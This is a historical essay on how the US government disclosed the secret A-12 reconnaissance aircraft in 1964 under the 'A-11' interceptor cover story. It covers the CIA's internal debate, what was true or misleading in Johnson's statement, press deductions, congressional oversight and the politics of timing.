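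In *The Secret Life of the A-11*, the journalist Cater (1964) described a long dispute between officials who wanted disclosure and a CIA that opposed it. The internal papers show that the agency was more divided than this. The office that ran OXCART had favoured disclosure since April, Carter was against it, and McCone mostly wanted to be ready. Cater also reported that the government had persuaded aviation journalists who knew of the plane to censor themselves, which fits the editor's conditional promise.

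### Lockheed's head start

Scoville and McMillan argued that the secret would get out. In the autumn of 1963 supporters of surfacing found a stronger argument, that secrecy did harm even while it succeeded because it kept others from using what Lockheed had learned. Lockheed had learned at public expense how to build a titanium aircraft that could cruise at Mach 3. That knowledge would help the Air Force with the B-70, a supersonic bomber then in development, and would help any company that wanted to build the supersonic airliner that Congress was discussing. Several of the president's advisers complained to McCone that Lockheed had a $700 million head start over its competitors. The figure matches the total McCone gave Johnson that November for developing and building the fifteen aircraft, so it probably measured what the government was paying, and a rival might have caught up for less.

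McCone took the complaint to Kennedy on 12 November. Kennedy told the CIA and the Defense Department to prepare a plan for surfacing, but to do nothing until they had talked to him again. He was assassinated ten days later. By the time President Johnson heard the arguments on 29 November, McNamara had become a strong advocate of surfacing. McCone recommended drafting a statement and keeping it in reserve. Johnson agreed with McCone and put the question off until February.

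Lockheed's head start was a weaker argument for telling the public than it seemed, because the government could have briefed other firms in secret and announced nothing. When the government disclosed the program, the firms that were to receive the technology still had to accept the same secrecy agreements as Lockheed. But relying on secret briefings alone would have been awkward, because it would have added whole companies to the 7,000 people already cleared, and some of the work was for a civilian airliner that Congress was debating in public.

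### What Soviet radar changed

McCone changed his mind between November and February, mainly because of a Soviet radar called TALL KING, according to Pedlow and Welzenbach. The A-12's designers had assumed that a radar operator could not follow it, because a small, very fast aircraft would return only weak, brief echoes that the operator would not recognise as one moving object. TALL KING had a computer that could evaluate the separate echoes and pick out those from a very high, very fast object, so the A-12 could be trackable even if it was as hard to see on radar as Lockheed had promised.

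Officials in Washington had known about the new radar since 1962. In April 1963 the CIA had Lockheed rebuild the chines, the sharp edges along the front of the fuselage, to change the aircraft's radar return. The work was expensive and turned out to be a mistake. On 7 February 1964, McCone reviewed how visible the aircraft was to radar. His technical advisers, Albert Wheelon and Jackson Maxey, agreed that both the Soviet long-range search radars and the radars that guided missiles could now detect it. In a memorandum to Carter on 10 February, McCone concluded that it was "impossible to fly the Ox over Soviet territory without detection" and noted that people had thought otherwise only eighteen months earlier.

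McCone reasoned that if higher authority ruled out secret flights over the Soviet Union, the A-12 would become an emergency aircraft, which the president could send somewhere quickly when tension was high and he accepted the risk. That raised the question of whether the CIA should keep it or hand it to the Air Force. McCone still thought it might be useful over China, Southeast Asia or Cuba. He also believed that the government would have to disclose the aircraft at some point because of the military versions. Besides, the CIA was "sure to have an accident", a forced landing at a public airport or a leak, any of which would reveal it. He treated when and how to disclose it as the questions still to settle.

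Killian and Land had wanted to protect the A-12's value for reconnaissance, which to its builders had always meant flights over the Soviet Union. Now that those flights were unlikely, secrecy protected much less. Part of their argument still held, because an enemy who could see the aircraft on radar might still be unable to shoot it down, and knowing its exact speed and altitude would have helped. But the government could announce an interceptor and still keep those figures secret.

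Officials acted within about two weeks of McCone's memorandum. The CIA's *Diary Notes* (1964) record that by 25 February the agency's senior staff expected the president to disclose the plane at his press conference that Saturday. Wheelon was responsible for coordinating the disclosure inside the agency. Everyone at the National Security Council meeting on Saturday 29 February supported the decision, and Johnson made his announcement the same day.

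### When waiting pays

The officials did not put numbers on any of this, but one can write their choice down as a simple rule. Suppose that each month the holder of a secret either makes a controlled disclosure or waits another month. Let:

- V be the value of another month's secrecy,
- h be the chance of a forced disclosure during that month,
- D be the extra cost of a forced disclosure compared with a controlled one.

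If the holder waits, there is a chance of 1 − h that the secret lasts the month, which is worth V. There is a chance of h that it fails, which costs D. Waiting beats disclosing now when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

(1 − h) × V > h × D

Rearranging gives:

h < V / (V + D)

If V = 1 and D = 30, a forced disclosure does as much extra harm as thirty months of secrecy do good. The threshold is then 1/31, or about 3.2 percent a month, and waiting is better if the chance of exposure is lower than that. If the value of secrecy halves to V = 0.5 and D stays at 30, the threshold falls to 0.5/30.5, or about 1.6 percent.

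If the monthly risk of exposure is 2 percent in both cases, the first favours waiting, with an expected gain of 0.98 − 0.60 = 0.38. The second favours disclosure, because the expected gain from waiting is 0.49 − 0.60 = −0.11. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody in 1963 estimated V or D, but they show how the radar finding could change McCone's mind without making a leak any more likely. Scoville and McMillan had argued that h was rising and that D was large. The radar finding lowered V, and so did the complaint about Lockheed, because any harm secrecy does the country each month is subtracted from its value.

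By February 1964 the A-12 had been flying for 22 months without public exposure, but that record was little help in judging whether h was above the threshold. If the true risk of exposure had been 1 percent a month, the chance of avoiding it for 22 months would have been about 80 percent. At 3 percent a month, the chance would still have been about even. Officials who pointed to the record and officials who expected exposure any day could therefore both have been reasonable.

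The crash record allows a rough guess at h. The A-12 fleet made 573 flights up to the end of 1963 and lost one aircraft. In 1964 it flew about 49 times a month, so at the same accident rate it had roughly an 8 percent chance of losing an aircraft each month. If one crash in three revealed the secret, crashes alone would put h a little under 3 percent, and leaks and sightings would raise it. This estimate rests on a single accident and a guessed one-in-three chance of exposure, but it is close to the higher threshold and well above the lower one.

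The rule differs most from what happened in treating disclosure as all or nothing. Officials revealed the interceptor and kept the A-12 hidden, so the V they gave up was only the value of hiding the interceptor. They also expected the announcement to protect the rest of the secret. They therefore had less to lose from surfacing than the rule suggests, which probably helps to explain why there were no objections by the end of February.

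It also covers only one month at a time. Disclosure cannot be undone, so a government that waits keeps the option to disclose later. In January 1963 Kennedy did not know how well satellites would work or whether he would need the A-12 over Cuba, which was a reason to wait even at a risk somewhat above the threshold. The aircraft was not ready for missions until late 1965, so the value of secrecy in 1963 lay mostly in the future. For those years, V is best read as the value of delaying the Soviet response by a month.

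The holder of the secret can also change h. The CIA lowered it with secrecy agreements, instructions to air traffic controllers and appeals to editors, and raised it by letting more companies and officials in on the secret.

Finally, the answer depends on whose losses are counted in V and D. Scoville counted demands for an investigation in Congress as one of the dangers of a forced disclosure. A legislator who had voted for the funding without knowing what it was for might have counted the investigation as a benefit.

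## What the President said on 29 February 1964, and what was false

President Johnson read the announcement at his first televised press conference, after naming several new officials. He told reporters that he did not expect to discuss the aircraft further that day and that his press secretary, Pierre Salinger, would arrange for them to get some more information.

According to the Washington Star's *Transcript of the President's First TV Press Conference* (1964), Johnson said that the United States had developed an "advanced experimental jet aircraft, the A-11". He said it had flown for sustained periods at more than 2,000 miles an hour and above 70,000 feet, and far outperformed any other aircraft in the world. Several A-11s, he said, were being tested as long-range interceptors at Edwards Air Force Base in California. He also said that work had begun in 1959 and that "appropriate members"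 of Congress had known about it from the start. Johnson credited Lockheed with the aircraft, Pratt & Whitney with the engine, and Hughes with the missile system. He singled out the mastery of titanium, which he said would help the companies working on a supersonic airliner. He said he was disclosing the programme to permit the "orderly exploitation" of its technology, but that its detailed performance would stay secret.

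McIninch dates the press conference to Monday 24 February, which must be a slip. The Star printed its transcript on Sunday 1 March and reported that the conference took place the day before. *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* (1964) scheduled the statement for 11 a.m. on Saturday 29 February. The LBJ Presidential Library's *Presidential Statement on the A/11 Aircraft* (1964), a folder of papers from that morning's National Security Council meeting, has the same date.

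### Sorting the claims

An official can keep a fact from the public by withholding it, misleading people about it or lying about it. Misleading people means saying something true, or at least defensible, so that they come to believe something false. Lying means saying something you believe is false. Someone who reads out a false sentence in good faith has not lied, although whoever drafted it may have.

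Sorted this way, Johnson's main claims look like this:

| What Johnson said | What was so | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The A-11 had flown at over 2,000 mph and above 70,000 feet | An A-12 had done both. The interceptor had not reached that speed | True of the A-12, false of the interceptor |
| It far outperformed every other aircraft | It did, apart from rocket-powered research craft such as the X-15 | True, with that exception |
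| It was capable of flying thousands of miles | Lockheed had designed it to, but the first long flight at high speed came in January 1965 | True of the design, not yet demonstrated |
| Work began in 1959 | Work on the A-12 did. The Air Force ordered the interceptor in October 1960 | Misleading |
| Several A-11s were at Edwards | None was there | False |
| Those aircraft were undergoing tests as interceptors | The Air Force did have three interceptors to test, but the CIA had nine A-12s, which were built for spying | Misleading |
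| The purpose of disclosure was to make use of the technology | This was one reason. Johnson left out the fear of exposure and the wish to protect the A-12 | Misleading |
| Appropriate members of Congress had been fully informed | The CIA had briefed 21 members by April 1963 | Misleading |
| Lockheed, Pratt & Whitney and Hughes were the contractors, and the project had mastered titanium | They were, and it had | True |
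| Detailed performance would stay classified | It did | True, and openly withheld |

Most of the President's deception came from true statements about the wrong aircraft. Only one claim was false on every reading, a minor one about where some planes were parked.

### One name for two aircraft

Kelly Johnson suggested calling the aircraft the A-11, according to Robarge. That was the name of a design he drew up in March 1959, which Edwin Land's committee rejected because it would show up too well on radar. Lockheed reworked the design to reflect less radar, called the result the A-12, and never built the original A-11. McIninch adds that "A-11" later became the design name for the interceptor, and Bundy used it that way in his top-secret memorandum. The name was new to the public, and slightly odd, since the letter A usually marked Navy attack planes.

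The name "A-11" let Johnson attribute one aircraft's achievements to another. On 3 February 1964, less than four weeks before the announcement, an A-12 had held Mach 3.2 at 83,000 feet for ten minutes, the programme's first sustained flight at the design speed. Johnson's speed and altitude figures were therefore true of the A-12, and even understated its performance. But the YF-12A interceptor, the plane he was about to show reporters, had not flown faster than Mach 2.6, or about 1,700 miles per hour. His claim about speed was true if "A-11" meant the whole family of aircraft, but not if it meant the YF-12A.

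The President never said which he meant, and people naturally assumed the second. "Take-Off to the Future," in *Time*, described the A-11 as an interceptor that flew higher and faster than any jet in history. The article combined the A-12's flying record with the YF-12A's job, as the President's statement had encouraged readers to do.

Before the announcement, security officers briefed practically everyone with clearance to keep the names A-11 and A-12 separate. After it, people with clearance could talk about the A-11, within the limits of the president's statement, but the A-12 was still as secret as before.

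### Two hot aircraft at Edwards

Johnson said that several A-11s were being tested at Edwards "now", but none had ever been there. The three YF-12As were at the secret site in Nevada where the CIA tested its A-12s. Pilots hurriedly flew two of them to Edwards. When crews pushed them into a hangar, the aircraft were still so hot from the flight that they set off the sprinklers, which drenched the people waiting to receive them.

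The White House seems to have intended the aircraft to be at Edwards by the time the president said they were. In a memorandum written before the announcement, Bundy authorised McNamara and McCone to position A-11 aircraft there. He also asked them to tell everyone with an OXCART clearance how far the disclosure went, but somebody wrote "after Sat." in the margin beside that request, and the announcement was on a Saturday. McIninch reports that project officials knew an announcement was coming but not exactly when, and that it caught them by surprise. The move may have gone wrong because the people who had to carry it out were not told the details in time.

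The president may well have believed what he said about Edwards, in which case he did not lie. The drafters have less of an excuse, because even if both planes had reached Edwards on the Friday night, just before the announcement, the "extensive tests" Johnson described had taken place in Nevada. Mentioning Edwards, a well-known base that reporters could later visit, kept attention away from the Nevada site.

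From then on the interceptors flew at Edwards in what McIninch calls "a considerable glare of publicity". Correspondents went to see them and the press published pictures, while the A-12s carried on in Nevada.

### The speed record

After the president boasted about the A-11's speed, the White House said in a further statement that the plane had repeatedly broken the world speed record in secret. The Soviet Union held the official record, at 1,665 miles per hour. Johnson had told the Defense Department to break it again under international rules, so that it would count.

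Robarge quotes this as part of the first announcement, but the Star's transcript of 29 February does not include it. A CIA memorandum dates the statement to 11 April, six weeks later, which is almost certainly correct. That date also fits the earliest memorandum Robarge cites on the record attempt, which is from 28 April.

The Defense Department now had to find an aircraft that could set the record. Of the four A-12s in use for test flights, only one, known as Article 121, had reached the necessary speed. CIA leaders strongly opposed using it because a record attempt would delay the test programme and put the aircraft at risk. An international aviation body whose officials had no clearance would also oversee the attempt, and observers would notice the differences between the CIA's plane and the Air Force's. The managers of the Air Force interceptor were concentrating on its weapons and had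 little interest in speed.

A YF-12A at Mach 2.6 might have narrowly beaten the Soviet figure. But an official speed of about 1,700 miles per hour would have been embarrassing after the president had told the world that the A-11 flew at more than 2,000. It would have given outsiders a certified measurement of the public aircraft that contradicted the cover story.

The CIA kept the A-12 out of the record attempts, and the government waited until the YF-12A interceptor was fast enough. On 1 May 1965, Colonel Robert Stephens and Lieutenant Colonel Daniel Andre set a record of 2,070 miles per hour in a YF-12A over a straight course at Edwards. *Statement by the President on the New Speed Records* (Johnson, 1965) announced it the same day, along with a record of 1,688 miles per hour over a closed course, which another crew had set in the same aircraft. By then, fourteen months after the first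 announcement, the public aircraft could do what the president had claimed.

### As much truth as possible

Scoville's CIA memorandum had called for a cover story as truthful as the A-12's secrecy allowed. He did not defend this rule at length, but there are good reasons for it. Reporters could check that Lockheed had built the plane and Pratt & Whitney the engine, and they could visit Edwards and see an interceptor with a radar and missiles. Nobody at Lockheed or Hughes had to remember an invented history, and officials could release more facts later without taking back the earlier ones.

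The pilot's survival had exposed the U-2's weather-flight story as false. No single discovery could have exposed the A-11 story in the same way, because the interceptor really existed.

Johnson's statement was in some ways more honest than Scoville's draft. It dropped the draft's misleading accounts of the design competition and of the need for secrecy, and gave no reason for keeping the project secret for nearly five years. But it included performance figures, which Scoville had wanted to leave out, and the speed it gave was the other plane's. The prototypes that Scoville had wanted on display at Edwards also arrived late.

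Each true detail was also a clue, and the most revealing was the date. Reporters knew that Lockheed had built the U-2 at Burbank and that Powers had been shot down in 1960, so an advanced Lockheed aircraft begun in secret in 1959 looked very much like the U-2's replacement. Johnson could have given October 1960 instead, when the Air Force ordered the interceptor. That date would have been more accurate for the plane on display and less helpful to anyone guessing at its origin.

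### What outsiders worked out

The first guesses appeared the next morning. Barrett (1964), in *2,000 MPH Jet*, a report for the New York Herald Tribune, began from a puzzle. A month earlier the Air Force had asked Congress for money to develop a new interceptor, and the president had now revealed a plane very like the one it wanted. Barrett offered three possible explanations:

- Lockheed had developed the A-11 to follow the U-2, and McNamara now wanted to use it as a fighter.
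- The public argument about a new interceptor had been a ruse to hide American progress from the Russians.
- The administration wanted to answer critics, especially Senator Barry Goldwater, who said that it was neglecting military aircraft.

The first was largely right. Barrett also reported that government sources admitted the plane could be used for reconnaissance. Scoville had wanted to claim a different purpose for it, but that part of the cover story lasted less than a day.

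By April most reporters had gone further. Butz's *A-11 Blazes New Heights in Aircraft Performance* (1964), now on Air & Space Forces Magazine's website, called it the "obvious" conclusion that the A-11 had begun as a high-altitude CIA spy plane to replace the U-2. The evidence was the tight secrecy, the project's unusual management, and McNamara's refusal to state the plane's original purpose. None of this evidence came from the photographs. Killian and Land had feared that disclosing one version would give away the design, but officials revealed the CIA's role mostly through their behavior.

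McNamara told a press conference that the A-11 was an interceptor and that he had nothing further to say about its use. When a reporter asked whether it had been designed as one, he replied, "I don't think that I said that, and I would rather not say." He was avoiding a lie, but his evasion was revealing, because an official with a real interceptor would have had no reason to avoid the question.

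Claude Witze, a senior editor at the same magazine, reached a similar view for different reasons. In a column that the CIA filed together with Cater's article, he argued that nobody develops an interceptor by building a very fast, high-flying plane with limited manoeuvrability and then testing whether it can intercept anything, because designers would build that ability in from the start. He also argued that an interceptor would not have needed more secrecy than the F-108, an earlier Mach 3 interceptor that the Air Force had planned in public before abandoning it. Generals had also been calling for a new interceptor in speeches, which made little sense to him if they knew they already had one. Witze thought the CIA might have paid for the plane, but he cared more about whether the administration was using it to manipulate public opinion.

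The outsiders did less well on numbers, though better than one might expect:

| | Outside estimates, spring 1964 | The record |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft flying | About a dozen, in the headlines | Nine A-12s and three interceptors |
| Cruising altitude | 90,000 to 125,000 feet in most press reports; 70,000 to 80,000 in Butz | 83,000 feet reached at full speed by February 1964; 80,000 on the first mission in 1967 |
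| Range | About 3,500 miles in Butz, or over 5,000 with the best possible engines and aerodynamics | About 4,600 miles by design |
| First flight | 1963, in Butz | April 1962 |
| Cost | $500 million to $1 billion in Butz; rumours of up to $1.5 billion in Cater | About $700 million for fifteen aircraft, including $300 million still to be spent |

The figure of a dozen was correct for the whole family of aircraft, but only three of them were interceptors, so anyone who knew both numbers would have asked what the other nine were for.

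Butz's estimate of the altitude shows how far careful work could go. In level flight, each square foot of wing has to hold up its share of the plane's weight. The lift it produces is the dynamic pressure of the oncoming air multiplied by a lift coefficient, and published NASA reports put that coefficient at about 0.1 for planes of this type flying efficiently. His calculation then ran as follows:

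1. At Mach 3 and 70,000 feet, the dynamic pressure is nearly 600 pounds per square foot. Multiplying by 0.1 gives a lift of about 60 pounds per square foot.
2. Suppose the plane weighs 150,000 pounds at take-off and burns 25,000 pounds of fuel on the way up. With a wing of 2,000 square feet, each square foot then carries 62.5 pounds, so the plane can start its cruise at about 70,000 feet.
3. With all its fuel gone it weighs 75,000 pounds, or 37.5 per square foot. The thinner air at 80,000 feet is then enough to hold it up.

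The same method ruled out more extreme reports that the A-11 could cruise at 125,000 feet and Mach 4. Its structure would have had to be as light for its size as that of a Piper Cub, a small propeller plane.

Butz put the altitude too low partly because he overestimated the plane's weight. Lockheed's 1959 proposal gave a fully loaded weight of 110,000 pounds, including 64,600 pounds of fuel. With the same wing but no fuel, the plane would have had a wing loading of less than 23 pounds per square foot and could have flown well above 80,000 feet. Butz was still much closer than most of the press. His upper figure matched the altitude of the CIA's first mission over North Vietnam, though a test aircraft had reached 90,000 feet by then.

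Butz also pointed out that Johnson had called the A-11 "capable" of flying thousands of miles, which did not mean it had done so. He was right, as the first such flight was still nine months away. But he suggested that the plane might have a crew of three and might burn an exotic boron fuel, and neither was true of the A-12.

### From guess to confirmation

The press had worked out the CIA's role within weeks, but the government had not confirmed it, and the lack of confirmation still protected a good deal.

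First, the reporters' guess was about the CIA's past role. They thought the agency had ordered the plane and that the Air Force was now trying to find a use for it. Butz even asked whether satellites had made such aircraft unnecessary, leaving the A-11 as an expensive experiment. He does not seem to have suspected that the CIA still had its own fleet and was preparing it for missions. The cover story no longer hid the aircraft's origin, but it still hid the CIA's fleet and preparations, which were the more important secret.

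The correct guess was also mixed up with wrong ones. American press reports in the spring of 1964 described the plane as a spy plane, an interceptor or a multipurpose weapon, and gave its altitude as anything from 70,000 to 125,000 feet. Official confirmation would have shown readers which reports to believe. This is probably why Spurgeon Keeny, in a handwritten note to Bundy, opposed releasing anything beyond the president's statement. Officials had prepared questions and answers for Salinger's briefing, and each answer could help someone tell the correct guesses from the wrong ones.

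The remaining secrecy was more useful in diplomacy than against Soviet air defences, because official confirmation matters most to people who have to act in public. A government that let the CIA use its airfields could ignore speculation in an American magazine, but it would have had to respond to an American admission. Soviet air-defence planners could start preparing as soon as they thought the A-11 was likely to be a spy plane, without waiting for an admission.

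The announcement also gave people near the test site and along the flight paths a plane to blame for sonic booms, but it named the wrong plane. Robarge writes that they complained about the booms especially after February 1964.

McIninch wrote his history after the programme had ended, when both the history and the aircraft's real name were still classified. The released copy carries the stamp "Approved for release 1994" and the date 2 July 1996. Its release is the earliest official acknowledgement that can be dated with any confidence, though there may have been an earlier one. If it was the first, the public had guessed the CIA's role about thirty years before the government confirmed it. The CIA released hundreds more documents in September 2007, when it put an A-12 on display at its headquarters.

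## Who was told first, and the politics of timing

On Wednesday 26 February 1964, three days before the announcement, McCone met President Johnson alone and told him about a problem in Congress. The few legislators who knew about OXCART wanted to tell their committees before the president told the public. Carl Vinson and Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committees of the House and the Senate, wanted to brief their members. Clarence Cannon, the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, wanted McCone to meet his subcommittee, and George Mahon, a senior member of the same committee, wanted to brief his own subcommittee. They had kept a large secret from their colleagues and presumably did not want them to learn it from television.

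McCone wrote in *Memorandum for the Record by Director of Central Intelligence McCone* that he suggested telling the committees on Saturday morning, "practically concurrently" with the announcement. Members could then say they had known in advance, but the press would have no time to get the story first. Johnson was "very much against this" and thought that if he spoke on Saturday, the committees could hear on Monday. McCone warned that this would cause the chairmen a great deal of trouble, and Johnson called Russell but did not reach him. McCone and Bundy discussed the question several times that day, once at Jacqueline Kennedy's house while the president was there, though Bundy thought it was the wrong occasion to ask him. McCone wrote that the CIA should do nothing about Congress until Johnson decided.

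### Allies before committees

Bundy's memorandum settled the order:

| Who | What they would receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional leaders with OXCART clearance | A briefing on what they could tell their committees | Before the announcement |
| NATO allies, Japan and Australia | The president's statement, in confidence | Up to 24 hours ahead, but not before Saturday morning in European capitals |
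| The British prime minister | The same news, in a private letter from Johnson | Within the same limits |
| Other members of the committees | The approved information, from their own leaders | Not before 11 a.m. on Saturday |
| The public | The president's statement | 11 a.m. on Saturday |

Any further briefing needed White House approval. The result was close to what McCone had asked for. The committees were told two days earlier than under Johnson's plan but still got no advance notice, while a minister in Paris who heard at nine in the morning had eight hours' warning.

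There was a case for telling the allies first. After the Soviet Union shot down Powers's U-2, Pakistan and Norway had to answer for a flight they did not control. A government that expects awkward questions from its own press, or from Moscow, needs a few hours to prepare. Waiting until Monday to tell senators would not have harmed foreign relations.

The allies got more notice than the committees but learned no more of the truth, because the text they received in confidence was the cover story. The State Department wanted to tell its own ambassadors more. It proposed sending them the statement and the questions and answers prepared for Salinger, and admitting to them that the CIA had managed the programme. McCone agreed to share both documents but refused to let the ambassadors be told of the CIA's role.

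Colonel Ledford, whose office ran OXCART, then objected to sending the questions and answers as well. In the CIA's *Proposed Transmission of OXCART Surfacing Background Information to U. S. Ambassadors* (1964), he argued that each ambassador would interpret them differently, and that an intelligent reader could infer from them that the CIA was behind the project. He also worried that the Soviet Union might intercept the State Department's messages. Without the background, he wrote, an ambassador could "respond truthfully" that he knew nothing beyond the statement. Ledford signed the memorandum on the day of the announcement, so it may have come too late to make a difference.

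### Who counted as an appropriate member

The "appropriate members" in Johnson's statement numbered 21 in April 1963, or about 4 percent of Congress, and came mostly from the Armed Services and Appropriations Committees. Cater heard a similar total from an insider, who said that no more than ten members in each house had known. The chairman and senior minority member of each Armed Services Committee advised on which colleagues to tell. Johnson's claim that the appropriate members were fully informed may therefore have been true, but only because a handful of people had decided who was appropriate.

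Far more people outside Congress knew, including thousands in industry with clearances. Robert Hotz of *Aviation Week*, who had no clearance, seems to have known something by the end of 1962. According to Aviation Week's *Check 6 Revisits* (2024), he wrote after the announcement that his magazine had chosen to publish nothing about the project before then except a short tribute to Kelly Johnson in December 1962.

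Senator Gordon Allott, a Colorado Republican on the subcommittee that approved the defence budget, protested in the Senate that no one had mentioned the A-11 in its long closed hearings. In an April speech, printed in the Congressional Record (1964) under the heading "Secrecy and the A-11 Program", he said that most members of the subcommittee apparently knew nothing of the plane. Yet they had heard three years of testimony about the B-70 bomber and its reconnaissance version, the RS-70, which raised many of the same technical questions. He put the cost at between $100 million and $500 million and asked where the money had been hidden in the budget. Russell, the subcommittee's chairman, had told Allott that he himself was fully informed. Allott replied that this did not relieve the other members of their duty to account for the money to their own states.

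Scoville had foreseen trouble of this kind. His memorandum of April 1963 named five more members whom the CIA should probably brief before any announcement:

- Senator John McClellan, who was leading the TFX investigation
- Senator Karl Mundt, a Republican on McClellan's subcommittee
- Senator Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader in the Senate
- Representative Charles Halleck, the Republican leader in the House
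- Senator Barry Goldwater, a likely presidential candidate

Scoville hoped that briefing them might "quell any Congressional conflagration" before it began. He seems to have picked them for the trouble they could cause, since most of them were not responsible for overseeing the programme. Unusually for a disclosure, the briefing would also have limited what critics could say publicly, because it would have bound them to secrecy.

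Johnson had praised the A-11 project for mastering titanium, but McNamara had turned down Boeing's design for the TFX partly because it used so much titanium. McClellan threatened to reopen his hearings, which suggests that nobody had briefed him or that the briefing did not work. The contradiction was less damning than it looked, because OXCART had also taught the Pentagon how expensive titanium was. McNamara could hardly have cited that experience in public while the programme was secret.

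Scoville correctly predicted that neither party could easily exploit the secret, since a Republican administration had begun the programme and a Democratic one had continued it. Allott was a Republican and McClellan a Democrat, and their complaints were mostly about how the Pentagon treated Congress.

### Cannon's five

The money for secret programmes went through a group of five members of the House Appropriations Committee, led by Cannon. He was 85 and would not tell Cater what the group was doing in 1964, but he was happy to explain how it began. During the Second World War he had found $800 million unaccounted for in the budget. Military officials would say only that it was for a life-and-death race with the Germans. Cannon, who thought it was for some sort of death ray, approved it and then another billion dollars the next year, still without an explanation.

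When a third huge request arrived, Cannon refused. The Pentagon then flew him and four colleagues to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, a secret site built for the atomic bomb project. The site's size impressed them, but they were disappointed to learn that all this effort would produce only another explosive. The next day they met to vote on the money. "We didn't even look at each other," Cannon recalled. The same group, with three new members, later reviewed the spending on the U-2 and the A-11.

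The group's one real power of oversight was to refuse money. If Cannon remembered correctly twenty years later, that power worked the first time he used it, but he had already approved $1.8 billion before he tried. People who had testified before the group told Cater that it worked hard and reviewed the programmes carefully. They may have been right, but they were the people the group was supposed to check, and Cater gives no example of its refusing money for either spy plane.

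The group was also poorly equipped to challenge what it heard. Cater thought Congress lacked the experts to judge the Pentagon's plans independently, and five members sworn to secrecy could not easily bring any in. Cannon chose the others himself and said he had made only one mistake. A chairman who picks people for their discretion will probably not pick many who like to object. Pozen's point about the kinds of people who share a secret applies here, since all five had the same job and the same chairman.

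Still, five careful members could probably tell whether a secret programme was a scandalous waste, but they could do little about how the secret affected everyone else's decisions. Allott and his colleagues spent three years considering the B-70 and RS-70 without knowing that Lockheed was building, and from 1962 flying, another Mach 3 aircraft. That was plainly relevant to whether the country should buy a Mach 3 bomber and how much it should pay, yet the members who knew could not mention it in the debate. Although Cannon's group could approve OXCART on behalf of Congress, members who had never heard of it could not weigh it against the alternatives.

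Cannon defended the arrangement by pointing to "the proclivity of members of Congress to talk about everything they know". The risk was real, but the members who knew had a better record than he implied. The signs of exposure that worried the CIA in 1963 came from the aviation business and the press, and nobody blames a legislator in the papers from that year. This suggests that the government could have told every member of the two subcommittees that approved the defence budget, though it does not show that all 535 members of Congress could have kept the secret.

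### The interceptor money

The announcement came during a budget fight. The Air Force wanted to develop a new bomber and a new interceptor, and many members of Congress wanted to fund them over McNamara's objections. Aviation Week (1964) reported in its 24 February issue that the funding had passed its first test and that McNamara remained "firmly opposed".

Three days later, the bill authorising the year's aircraft, missiles and ships reached the Senate floor. Senator George McGovern tried to remove $52 million for the bomber and lost 64 to 20, according to Voteview's *88th Congress > Senate > Vote 269* (1964). The Senate then passed the bill 80 to 0, also according to Voteview. The House had approved a further $40 million for the interceptor, and the two houses still had to agree on a final text in conference.

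Johnson announced the A-11 two days after the Senate vote, and the conference then dropped the $40 million. The Congressional Record for 6 April shows that Johnson signed the bill on 20 March.

Cater reported that defeating such spending was a strong additional motive for the timing, and that the announcement caused the conference to reject the money. The dates fit his account, and few people would pay to start developing an interceptor if the country seemed to have a better one already. McNamara, by then a strong supporter of surfacing, also had the most to gain in the budget fight. But Cater did not say who had told him this, and the announcement would probably have come at about this time anyway, given Johnson's earlier decision to wait until February and McCone's conclusions about Soviet radar. The budget fight may have influenced the choice of day more than the decision to announce.

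A telephone call between Johnson and McNamara two days after the announcement shows how much domestic politics was on their minds. In the University of Virginia Press' *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 2 March 1964*, McNamara praised the press conference and complained that the Air Force was secretly feeding Goldwater's attacks on American missiles, partly because it wanted a new bomber. He thought that he now had Goldwater "dampened down for the minute". He was describing a plan to have the Navy claim that it could win a war without the Air Force, and neither man mentioned the A-11.

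Whatever the motive, Congress made its decision with poor information. Representative Frank Becker, a New York Republican, tried to restore the interceptor money and told the House that "we have no real information" about the A-11. He was right to be suspicious, since the Air Force never got more than its three prototypes. The $40 million Congress saved was less than the cost of one aircraft of the family, including development. McNamara may have been right that the country did not need a new interceptor, but the conferees could not have known how weak a reason the A-11 was for thinking so.

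### The SR-71 in an election summer

On 24 July 1964 Johnson opened another press conference by announcing the SR-71. *SR-71… or RS-71?* (Leone, 2018) reprints the statement from a book by Colonel Richard Graham, who obtained it from the Johnson library. The plane would fly at more than three times the speed of sound and above 80,000 feet, with "the most advanced observation equipment" in the world. The "billion-dollar program" had begun in February 1963, and flight tests would start in early 1965. Johnson said the plane was for hostilities and other confrontations between military forces, which avoided any suggestion of another U-2 affair. Three months after Allott's complaint, he said again that appropriate members of Congress had been kept fully informed.

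Security explains this announcement less well than the one in February, and McMillan had thought in October 1963 that it could probably wait until 1965. No SR-71 had flown by July 1964, so no airline pilot could have seen one and none could have crashed. Lockheed's workforce and the preparations at Beale might have given the plane away, and a billion dollars was hard to hide. An acknowledged Air Force spy plane also gave the government something to point to when reporters said that the A-11 looked like one. But the interceptor already provided cover for the A-12's test flights, and the government could still have had most of those benefits by announcing the SR-71 the following spring.

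The political explanation fits the date better, since the Republicans had nominated Goldwater in San Francisco the week before. SR71 Blackbird Facts' *The First Public Acknowledgment Of The Existence Of The SR71 Blackbird* (2013), an unsigned blog post, calls the announcement "blatant political hay-making". It is a weak source and wrongly says the convention was still in session, but it also reports that the Republican platform accused the administration of failing to start a single new major strategic weapon system. Johnson's statement reads very much like a reply. He announced "a major new strategic manned aircraft system" and gave a starting date during Kennedy's presidency, whereas in February he had dated the A-11 to 1959, when Eisenhower was president. He also mentioned that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had stressed the need for strategic reconnaissance when they reviewed the RS-70, the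 aircraft his critics accused him of neglecting. However, the SR-71 carried no weapons, so it did not fully answer the platform's charge about weapon systems.

Johnson discussed the statement with McNamara by telephone at 1:23 that afternoon. The LBJ Library's *Telephone conversation # 4329* (1964) summarises a three-minute call about Midwestern governors' complaints that their states did not get a fair share of defence contracts, and about the press statement on the "R-12" and how the plane compared with the A-11. The library files the call under "National politics", among other headings, but the governors' complaints would be enough to explain that. The summary shows that Johnson was personally involved in the statement on the day he made it, but gives no reason for the date. In a second call, at 5:56, Johnson told McNamara about a meeting with Goldwater. The summary of that call includes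 a request to fly on the new R-12, apparently from Goldwater.

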